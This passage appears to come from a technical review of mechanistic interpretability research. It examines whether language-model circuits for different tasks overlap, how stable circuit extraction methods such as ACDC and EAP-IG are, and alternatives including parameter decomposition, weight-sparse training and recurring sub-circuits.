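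This criticism applies less to the 78% overlap between IOI and Colored Objects in GPT-2 Medium, because those circuits contain only attention heads and overlap much less with the circuits for other tasks. General infrastructure also would not explain why making the inhibition heads attend to the wrong colors makes the mover heads favor the correct color.

The new results are a bigger problem for studies that rely on ablation. For example, Lan and colleagues tested number sequences and arithmetic in Llama-2-7B but did not include an unrelated task for comparison.

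### Editing a model through its circuits

Changing the weights in a circuit probably carries less risk of side effects than the specificity gap suggests. Even if ablating the addition circuit also ruins IOI, editing its weights might not, because an edit is usually much smaller than an ablation. It adjusts some of what a component does and leaves the rest in place.

In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) edited individual facts by training small additional matrices only within the model's circuit for a question about that fact. In GPT-2 Large, the edited model answered 67.7% of multi-step questions correctly, compared with 15.1% when they trained the same number of random edges and 39.3% when they trained all edges. Scores on two unrelated tests changed by 0.10 and 0.24 percentage points, compared with 0.34 and 1.24 for similar training across the whole model. The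 circuits for different facts overlapped more than random ones would, yet a single edit did little harm. Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether thousands of edits to the same shared parts would interfere with each other.

A successful edit is weak evidence that the circuit was the right place to make it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that such an edit doesn't show that the location was necessary or better than others. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) tried 160 locations in LLaMA3-8B and others in two more models, and found that training almost any single location was enough to teach a model new facts. Location may matter more for whether the model can use a fact in further reasoning, as in the random-edge comparison, and for how much else the edit disturbs.

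Circuit overlap seems to help predict how much training on one task disturbs performance on another. *Reforming the Mechanism* trained Qwen2.5-3B on one pattern of logical reasoning at a time and measured how the model's accuracy on other patterns changed. The change tended to be larger when the circuits were more similar. The study calls this a law, but the correlation could also arise because similar logic problems have similar circuits and respond similarly to training.

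Edits worked better when the model was first trained to make its circuits for different patterns less alike. On the simplest problems, the model kept 94.3% of its previously correct answers on other patterns after an edit, up from 84.9% without this training. Accuracy on new examples of the intended pattern rose from 63.8% to 74.1%. The gains were smaller on the hardest problems. The training also included safeguards against unwanted changes, so separating the circuits may not account for all of the improvement.

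Edits could also target smaller units. *SCAN* (2026) edits a model through sparse, fine-grained circuits and reports that the model kept its general ability after 3,000 edits, while models edited with two other methods collapsed after about 2,000. This fits the greater specificity of neurons and features, but the methods also differ in other ways. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) edits one small piece of a weight matrix by hand to make a model write a surprised-face emoticon. It measures side effects separately on closely related tokens and on general text, which should make damage to a neighboring task easier to detect.

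*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) found that edits had large side effects, which the standard tests of the time had missed. The tests may also contain unsuitable questions. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) checked one widely used set and found that only about a third of the expected answers matched Llama 3 8B's answers before any edit. If the model was already wrong, a wrong answer after the edit doesn't show that the edit caused the error.

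Even edits to separate weights can interfere with each other. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) finds that training on different domains changes mostly different neurons, but that the domains share many of their most active neurons. For mathematics and question answering, the most active 10% of neurons in each layer had an IoU of 0.515, about ten times the value expected by chance. An active neuron isn't necessarily important, but later training on question answering did more damage to mathematics than to the other domains.

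### Separate abilities inside shared blocks

The lack of specificity in component circuits is compatible with the evidence that language, mathematics and social reasoning depend on partly separate neurons, because those neurons can be in the same MLP blocks. The circuits that Hanna and colleagues studied for ten tasks all contained every MLP block, yet circuits for grammar still worked better on other grammar tasks than on reasoning tasks. A module for arithmetic, if there is one, would more likely be a set of neurons spread over many blocks than a few blocks devoted to numbers.

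In the neuron studies, circuits became less specific as they grew larger. When Li and Subramani raised the cut-off from the top 10% of neurons to the top 30%, the average specificity gap under EAP-IG fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points. Han and colleagues also found that domains became less distinct when they included more neurons.

But low reuse between prompts complicates the idea of a module. Han and colleagues selected neurons for each task as a whole, so their groups include the neurons that matter across many prompts. On any one prompt, a model may rely mainly on neurons outside the task's circuit. These might still come from a larger pool that serves the same ability, with the model using different arithmetic neurons for each sum. Researchers could test this by checking whether neurons that matter for one sum but not for most others appear more often in circuits for other arithmetic tasks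 than in circuits for grammar. If they didn't, the groups would cover only the small part of each computation that recurs from prompt to prompt.

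## Is there one circuit per task to compare?

The overlap between two tasks' circuits is easy to interpret only if each task has one circuit. If a second extraction for the same task gives a quite different set of edges, some of the difference between two tasks' circuits does not come from the tasks. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how much the circuit for a single task can change by varying only how common the prompts' words were.

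### One copying task and 75 circuits

The task was to continue a repeated passage. The model reads six words, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and has to predict the sixth. The words are random, so only the repetition indicates the answer. In the corrupted prompt, other random words replace the five repeated ones.

Bayat Makou and colleagues sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data of the Pythia models, and matched the bands for word length. For a fifth condition, the control, they drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They extracted three circuits from newly sampled words for each condition in each of five models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits.

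They used ACDC, an automatic method that starts with the whole graph. It replaces each edge's value with its value from the corrupted prompt and removes the edge permanently if the model's output hardly changes. The resulting circuits clearly mattered for the task, since removing any of them reduced the model's accuracy to less than 0.5%.

The models at first seemed to use somewhat different circuits for common and rare words. In all five models, circuits for the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits for different bands. The differences were small but statistically reliable. The table also shows how often each circuit gave the right answer on its own band and on the others.

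| Model | IoU, same band | IoU, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

The circuits worked almost as well on the other bands as on their own. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization, because the circuits look specialized but seem to do the same computation. Repeating the extraction changed the edges far more than changing the band did. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits for a band, yet each circuit did about as well on the words sampled for the other two extractions as on its own words.

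The circuits have a common core, but counting only the edges that every circuit contains can miss much of it. The edges found in all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. Edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% in every model except the smallest, which was already poor at the task.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also added band-specific edges to the edges common to all five conditions. The gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band the edges came from. They define band-specific edges as those found in only one condition, and they report elsewhere that such edges contribute almost nothing to closing the gap between the common edges and the full circuits. But the gains here are as large as that whole gap, so the added sets probably included edges shared by several bands, which we would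 expect to help several bands. The accuracies in the table don't have this problem because they are for whole circuits.

However, those averages hide one larger difference in Pythia-1.4b, where circuits for the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common ones, but circuits for the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Circuit size may explain much of this difference, since the circuits for the rarest band contained 3.2% of the model's edges, compared with 2.5% for the most common band. In a second task, subject–verb agreement, circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and in four of the five models transfer was better from common words to rarer ones. Transfer was otherwise high in that task too.

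### Could the tests detect a real difference?

To check that their methods could detect two mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules, with a cue at the start of the prompt indicating which one applied. Under one rule, the model had to copy a token from the prompt. Under the other, it had to give the answer it had memorized for one token in the prompt and ignore everything else after the cue.

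In six of these models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and that memorized answers depended on MLP blocks. Circuits for the same rule had an average IoU of 0.79, while circuits for different rules had an average of 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms that use different kinds of component, but they might miss a subtler difference, such as when the same heads carry different information.

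Another experiment in the Pythia models replaced the residual stream at the end of one prompt with that from another prompt, in either the same band or a different one. In the four larger models, this made the model give the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time in both cases. But these figures come from the layer where swapping worked best, which was always late in the model. The activations may already have contained the answer by then, so the result shows that the model represents answers similarly across bands, but is weaker evidence of how it finds them.

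### Keeping edges or keeping whole components

How a circuit is tested can also hide differences between circuits. The strict test, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call edge-level evaluation, preserves only the circuit's own edges. The lenient test, source-level evaluation, preserves all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit contains any of them.

On the edges common to all five conditions, edge-level accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 across models, while source-level accuracy ranged from 0.51 to 0.99. The difference grew from 0.22 in the smallest model to 0.85 in the largest. In the largest model, the source-level test therefore made an incomplete set of edges look like a nearly complete circuit.

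Studies that define circuits by attention heads normally keep all of a head's outgoing connections when they keep the head. They can show that a set of heads is enough for a task, but not which connections between those heads the task needs.

### Two routes to the same answer

Redundancy explains how one mechanism can produce many circuits. Suppose either head A or head B can carry the answer to the end of the prompt. ACDC removes whichever head it tests first, because the other still works, and then has to keep the remaining head.

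Real heads are rarely perfect substitutes, but the choice between them can still be close to arbitrary. If removing A changes the output by almost exactly ACDC's threshold, a different sample of words may change whether ACDC removes it. Every removal also affects the tests that follow. Bayat Makou and colleagues found signs of such close decisions when they ranked the edges with EAP-IG. Between 59% and 84% of the edges found in only one condition would have missed the cut-off for a circuit of the same size, while the edges found in every condition mostly ranked well above it.

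*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes two interchangeable inputs as an OR gate. Including either input makes a circuit as faithful as including both, so preferring small circuits favors leaving one out. With an AND gate, where the effect depends on both inputs, or an adder, where each input contributes separately, leaving one out makes the circuit less faithful. The usual criteria of faithfulness and small size therefore ensure that a circuit includes the necessary parts, but not that it includes every part the model can use.

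A simple calculation shows how much this could lower the overlap. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model has two equally good edges for each step, and the extraction method picks one at random. Two extractions for this task would choose the same edge for about five of the ten steps. Together they would contain about 15 edges, so their IoU would be about 5/15, or 0.33, even though the model had not changed. If two different tasks used the same ten steps, their circuits would also have an IoU of about 0.33.

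Language models contain some redundancy of this kind. For example, the backup heads in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit take over when the mover heads fail. Redundancy might also explain why IOI and Colored Objects depend on different heads with similar roles in GPT-2 XL.

The copying experiment can't show how much of the variation comes from complete alternative routes and how much is noise from the extraction method. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that ablating several circuits together would give better evidence. Repeated extractions overlapped less in the larger models, as one might expect if those models have more alternative routes. Larger models also tend to have more edges to choose from, but this can't fully explain the lower overlap, because Pythia-1b has slightly fewer edges than Pythia-160m and its circuits still overlapped less.

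### Every possible circuit in a tiny network

Researchers can check every possible circuit in a very small network, though not in a language model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every subgraph by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

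They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR. A valid interpretation had to match the neurons' activations at every step, not just the final answer. Each circuit had 536 valid interpretations on average, so even researchers who agreed on the circuit could disagree about the algorithm.

Some of these 85 circuits may share the same mechanism. Méloux and colleagues did not require a circuit to be as small as possible, so adding a harmless edge to a working circuit would produce another one. However, they report that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation.

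As the toy networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations (combinations of a circuit and an interpretation) rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models are much larger but also learn far more tasks, so these results don't show which effect is stronger in them.

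Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Having several valid explanations may not always be a problem. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be good enough if it helps people predict or control the network. Multiple valid explanations are a bigger problem when comparing tasks, because IoU depends on which valid circuit the researchers found for each task.

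### Different circuits for different prompts

Some variation within a task is systematic. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* describes circuits for single prompts, drawn from a set of 3,000 IOI prompts with 15 wordings and both name orders. The answer to "Matthew and Robert had fun. Robert gave a ring to" is Matthew, which is the first name in that prompt but the second if the prompt begins "Robert and Matthew" instead.

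In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups according to the order of the names, regardless of wording. In Pythia-160M they grouped mainly by wording, and in Gemma-2 2B neither name order nor wording explained the groups well. Prompts that are varied enough for one model may therefore miss an important difference in another.

The groups were easier to separate when the comparison included both the components and the residual stream directions that carry information between them. For example, mover head 9.9 in GPT-2 small helps copy the correct name in both groups. But in typical circuits from the two groups, the signals it receives at the final word point in partly opposite directions (their cosine similarity is negative).

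When the answer is the second name, head 9.9 responds to a signal from four earlier heads that marks the name as the second item in a pair. When the answer is the first name, head 9.9 relies on more general cues about parallel structure. These descriptions are tentative because a language model wrote them after reading examples of text where each signal was strong.

Different heads can also receive much the same signal, as head 3.2 in one group and head 4.7 in the other do at the positions they attend from. If we counted shared heads, we would therefore take head 9.9 as evidence that the groups are similar and heads 3.2 and 4.7 as evidence that they differ, although the signals suggest otherwise in both cases.

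These groups are better evidence of different processing than the frequency bands are, because name order changes which cues identify the answer. But the study didn't run the circuits from one group on prompts from the other, so we can't tell whether each group needs its own circuit.

If a task has two such groups, its circuit can depend on how many prompts come from each. Suppose researchers keep the units that recur on at least half of the prompts, and 60% of the prompts put the answer before the other name. A unit that the model uses only on those prompts will enter the task's circuit, but a unit it uses only on the other 40% will not. If the proportions were reversed, the second unit would enter instead of the first. The measured overlap with another task could therefore change even though the model and the task stayed the same.

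### When the method matters more than the task

Redundancy and varied prompts can make one mechanism look like several. The extraction method can also make different mechanisms look alike by selecting similar components for every task. In Li and Subramani's experiments, the component circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the same task had an average IoU of only 0.23, while those that EAP-IG found for two different tasks averaged 0.56.

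Changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. This is probably largely because EAP-IG tends to rank MLP blocks highly. The average IoU between two tasks was 0.56 with this method, so a score of 0.56 is not strong evidence that two tasks share a mechanism.

Low overlap between two methods can also mean that one of them failed to find a valid circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared ACDC with EAP-IG on their copying task and found IoUs of 0.28 to 0.60. EAP-IG circuits of the same size as the ACDC circuits gave the right answer at most 15% of the time in the four larger models. They needed two to five times as many edges to reach about half of the full model's accuracy. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from EAP-IG missing necessary edges at that size, rather than from redundancy in the model.

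### What a sound comparison needs

The first requirement is to extract each task's circuit several times, with new prompts each time. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three extractions, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. Keeping only the edges that appear in most extractions gives a more stable circuit, and raised accuracy by about five percentage points in their study. The prompts should also cover different wordings and word orders, and researchers should check whether the circuits form groups before combining them.

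The overlap between repeated extractions then shows how high the overlap between two tasks could realistically be. One way to use this, along with the overlap expected by chance, is to calculate

relative overlap = (IoU between tasks − chance IoU) ÷ (IoU within a task − chance IoU).

A ratio near 1 means that circuits for two tasks differ no more than repeated circuits for one task. The ratio is about 0.95 for the frequency bands in Pythia-1.4b, treated as separate tasks, and about 0.11 for the two rules in the small transformers. The raw IoUs, 0.366 and 0.211, are much closer together. If a task's circuits hardly overlap with each other, the denominator is small and the ratio is unreliable.

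Low relative overlap doesn't prove that two tasks use different mechanisms, so researchers also need to run each task's circuit on the other task. They should preserve only the selected edges, compare the score with that of the task's own circuit, and use circuits of similar size where possible. They can also add the edges found in only one task's circuit to the edges both circuits share. If the added edges help both tasks equally, they are probably not specific to either.

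Repeating the comparison with a second extraction method would show whether the pattern depends on the method used. Both methods should produce faithful circuits, and the same pairs of tasks should be the most similar under each, though the exact IoUs needn't match.

These checks take a lot of compute with ACDC. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU hours for their copying circuits, although their largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters. Gradient-based methods such as EAP-IG can repeat the extraction with much less compute, but their circuits may need more edges to do the task at all.

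## Could a model be divided up better by something other than tasks?

A task is a label that people give to a set of prompts, and a model may process some of those prompts differently from others. The usual tests of a circuit don't reveal such differences. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* extracted one circuit from a mixture of two tasks in Llama-3.1-8B, addition and remembering which box holds which object. The circuit for addition alone had a faithfulness of −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone had 0.12 on addition. The circuit from the mixture had 0.92 on addition, the same as addition's own circuit, and 0.70 on boxes, compared with 0.60 for the boxes circuit. Its scores therefore gave no sign that the mixture contained two tasks.

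Ordinary tasks may be mixtures too. The same researchers wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as IOI with three people instead of two, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit did about as well on the other variant as the other variant's own circuit did. In 86 pairs, this was true of only one of the two circuits, and in 7 pairs it was true of neither.

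### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition divides a model without a list of tasks. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, which writes a model's weights as a sum of parts that meet three conditions as closely as possible:

- the parts add up to the original weights
- the model needs as few of them as possible on any one input
- each part is simple, which means that it spans few layers and few dimensions

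Suppose a small network receives five numbers, most of them zero, compresses them into two hidden numbers and then tries to recover the original five. Its first weight matrix has two rows and five columns, one column per input. We can split this matrix into five matrices, each with one of the original columns and zeros elsewhere. They add up to the original, and when only the third input is nonzero, only the third matrix has any effect. Standard ways of factoring a matrix would give at most two parts, because the matrix has only two rows, and each part would usually mix several inputs. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including one of this type.

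The first version needed a lot of memory because every part was as large as the whole model. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey used much smaller parts, each of which reads one pattern from the activations and writes one pattern in response. They also trained a function to estimate how necessary each part is on each input. During training, a part with an estimate of 0 may run at any strength between 0 and 1, while a part with an estimate of 1 must stay at full strength. The output should stay the same whichever of the allowed strengths the training procedure uses. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended this approach to transformers.

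*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* decomposed a model with four layers and 67 million parameters, leaving out only the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. This is the largest model that researchers have decomposed so fully in this way. Besides trying random strengths, the researchers searched for the combination that would do the most damage, which they call adversarial ablation. The decomposition has 9,972 active parts, and the model needs an average of 205 of them at each position in the text. The description is still far from complete. With only the necessary parts switched on, the model's prediction error rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level it had first reached after about 12% of its training.

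### What two similar sentences share

The researchers then traced how this model predicts "her" after "The princess lost" and "his" after "The prince lost". When they required the explanation to hold up under adversarial ablation, they needed 150 parts for the first sentence and 160 for the second. The two sets shared 95 parts at the same positions, which gives an IoU of 0.44. Random sets of these sizes would share two or three parts at most. The shared parts include a route that detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. Only the first set includes the route that carries the information that a princess is female.

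A more lenient test, which switches off everything outside the explanation, left only six parts for each sentence. Based on the published labels, the two sets share no parts. The same two sentences can therefore have an IoU of 0 or 0.44, depending on how strictly researchers test the explanation.

With only the six parts for the princess sentence switched on, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 normally, so the six parts pass a lenient test. They fail a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which of the other parts to switch back on and the probability falls below 0.0005. The researchers think the small set lacks the parts that suppress other predictions. They suspect that many published circuits have the same problem, because most studies use a lenient test. If they are right, some of the low overlap between tasks may come from leaving out shared parts.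 The strict test also has a problem, since an adversary can exploit random noise from parts that hardly matter in normal use.

Parameter decomposition can remove the overlap that arises when a single attention head or MLP block contains several unrelated mechanisms, but not the overlap that comes from general-purpose parts. For example, one part in the last layer helps the model attend to the previous token and matters on almost every token. It belongs to both the explanation for the princess sentence and the one for closing a bracket after "< u , v". Researchers can at least see exactly which part the two predictions share. Most parts of this model's attention layers also span several heads, so a count of shared heads may not correspond to any single mechanism.

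The separation isn't perfect, either. One part on the route that carries "female" also responds to scientific text, and a few others seem to have two unrelated functions.

The strict test could also make it easier to combine explanations. Mondorf and colleagues found that the circuit for reversing a string stopped working when they added the circuit for repeating one. If a sentence's explanation holds whatever else is switched on, adding the parts for another sentence can't disrupt it. Researchers could then merge explanations of single sentences into larger ones without first deciding which sentences belong to the same task. It isn't clear that the current decomposition is robust enough for this. The KL divergence between the model's output and the original was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search, but 40.2 after 320 steps.

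### Training a model with few connections

Another approach is to train a new model whose parts are easier to separate. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

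They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a given accuracy. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in an ordinary (dense) model with the same overall prediction error. The circuit for quotation marks has just 9 edges, each a single weight. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head then uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

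The disadvantage is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues also had trouble going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits understandable, and they don't expect the method to produce models that compete with the best dense ones.

Smaller circuits don't necessarily overlap less. A sparse model has fewer edges, so a circuit with a sixteenth of the edges may still take up a similar share of the model. Gao and colleagues mainly measured the size of their 20 circuits, not how much the circuits had in common. They also report that the main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9. The main parts of a circuit for counting nested brackets have 283 such edges. The edges that a circuit doesn't use could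 let its neurons serve other tasks. Gao and colleagues report that neurons in the more complex circuits often help with other tasks, though much less than in dense models.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models have an understandable role. The same is not true of dense models. An understandable weight can still belong to several circuits if several tasks depend on what it does.

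*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) gives more direct evidence on separation. A small network learned five related rules for calculating with binary sequences, and sparse training produced sets of weights that each mattered mainly for one rule. The network was not a language model, which produces all its answers through the same output. Each rule had its own output units, which may have made the rules easier to keep apart.

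Sparse training is the only approach here that changes how much a model's mechanisms overlap, since the others describe an existing model. It is unclear how far the results apply to dense models. Gao and colleagues tried to connect sparse and dense models by training a sparse model together with maps that translate its activations into those of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The dense model evidently represents the same information, but this doesn't show that it keeps that information as separate from other tasks as the sparse model does.

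### Looking for patterns that return

Researchers can also trace many individual prompts and look for groups of units that keep appearing. This has become easier because some newer methods don't need a corrupted prompt, so researchers don't have to decide in advance which contrast defines the task. They still have to choose which prediction to explain.

Arora and colleagues traced circuits of MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and showed that these circuits can be small. For subject–verb agreement, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form, with the attention heads left in place. The team then traced a separate circuit for each of 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The circuit for the Dallas question had 257 neurons. They picked out 23 of these with clear descriptions and sorted them by hand into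 six groups, including one for Texas and one that promotes the names of capitals.

Most of these groups had the expected effect when the researchers strengthened or weakened them. Weakening the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing the strength of one neuron from the group that promotes capitals alone made the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of the 50 questions.

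Sorting neurons by hand doesn't scale to thousands of prompts. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates it. The method calculates how much every input word contributes to each neuron's activation on each prompt, and how much the neuron contributes to each likely next word. It groups neurons that have similar profiles on the prompts where they appear together, and a language model then describes each group. On the state capitals, these descriptions predicted what activates each group about as well as human descriptions did (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78), and predicted the group's effect on the output better (0.81 and 0.65).

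However, the researchers still choose the number of groups and the prompts. Two neurons that play the same role in questions about capitals may play different roles elsewhere. Groups found on a single task are therefore parts of that task's circuit, and researchers need a broader set of prompts to test whether the groups are units of the model as a whole.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a trial of such a collection, using 1,000 short passages from Wikipedia with no task in mind. The researchers looked at the ten graphs that a language model rated most interesting and found two worth presenting. In one, the passage said that a highway "begins to follow the North", and features for rivers were active in the studied model before it wrote "Fork". Such examples can suggest new things to study, but two graphs out of 1,000 are far from a list of the model's recurring parts.

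*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) measures recurrence more systematically, tracing how a model comes to represent concepts such as toxicity and sentiment, with 100 prompts for each concept. The graphs differed from prompt to prompt, but the features that best predicted the concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. For toxicity and sentiment, the recurring features responded to particular words, so they probably didn't all recur just because they are useful for almost any text.

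### From one task to a sub-circuit

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found the best example of a recurring sub-circuit by starting with a task. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, they asked Llama-3.1-70B to write sentences of a given length, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". They replaced the activations that encoded the length with those from a prompt asking for a shorter sentence, which made the model more likely to write the final word early. The replacement stopped working after layer 18, so the model must have passed the length to later words by then. Three attention heads in that layer responded strongly to the length. One was most active early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third just before the end, so together they indicate how much of the sentence is left.

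The same mechanism seems to work when the prompt doesn't state a length. If a prompt contains two random strings of equal length, the model predicts that a third string will be equally long. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with those from shorter strings, the model predicted an earlier end to the third. The three heads also received string lengths and requested sentence lengths in a similar form, and a linear fit between the two explained at least 93% of the variation.

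Dunefsky and colleagues then used the output of these heads to search ordinary text for other places where the model counts down. They found the heads active in tables drawn with text characters and in tweets quoted in news articles, two cases that few people would have grouped as one task. The arrangement of lengths and positions matches one that earlier research found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which uses it to determine where to break a line.

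With this approach, we keep the overlap between tasks and try to explain it. Circuits for writing a ten-word sentence and for drawing a table would still share three heads, but we would know that both tasks involve counting down to a target. The approach is less useful for parts that don't recur, and the neuron and feature circuits discussed earlier vary a lot between prompts. We also can't use it to estimate how much of a model consists of such sub-circuits, because researchers publish the ones they can recognize.

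### Why researchers still need tasks

Researchers can test an explanation of how a model does a task because the task has right and wrong answers, but it is harder to say what would count as a mistake in a list of 10,000 parts. The alternatives also rely on tasks for much of their evidence. Gao and colleagues measure how understandable a model is by the size of its task circuits, and Arora and colleagues tested their automatic groups on questions about state capitals because people had already worked out how models answer them.

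Users also usually care about tasks. Someone who relies on a model for arithmetic wants to know which sums it is likely to get wrong, and the loading measure from de Varda and colleagues helps predict this from a circuit defined by a task. Similarly, Gao and colleagues found that their bracket circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so they predicted that the model would lose track of nested brackets in very long lists. The model did lose track, as did dense models of similar ability.

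A reasonable compromise is to keep studying one task at a time but not assume that each task has a single circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* proposes sorting a task's prompts by which edges matter on each one, then finding a separate circuit for each group. The groups needn't have sharp boundaries, though. When Qwen2.5-7B had to recall one of eight objects from a list, circuits for neighboring positions had IoUs of 0.60 to 0.76, and the overlap fell steadily with distance, to 0.41 between the first position and the eighth. The first position's circuit had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own position but only 0.27 on the eighth. One circuit clearly isn't enough for this task, but because the circuits change gradually from one position to the next, the number of circuits depends partly on where researchers choose to separate the groups.
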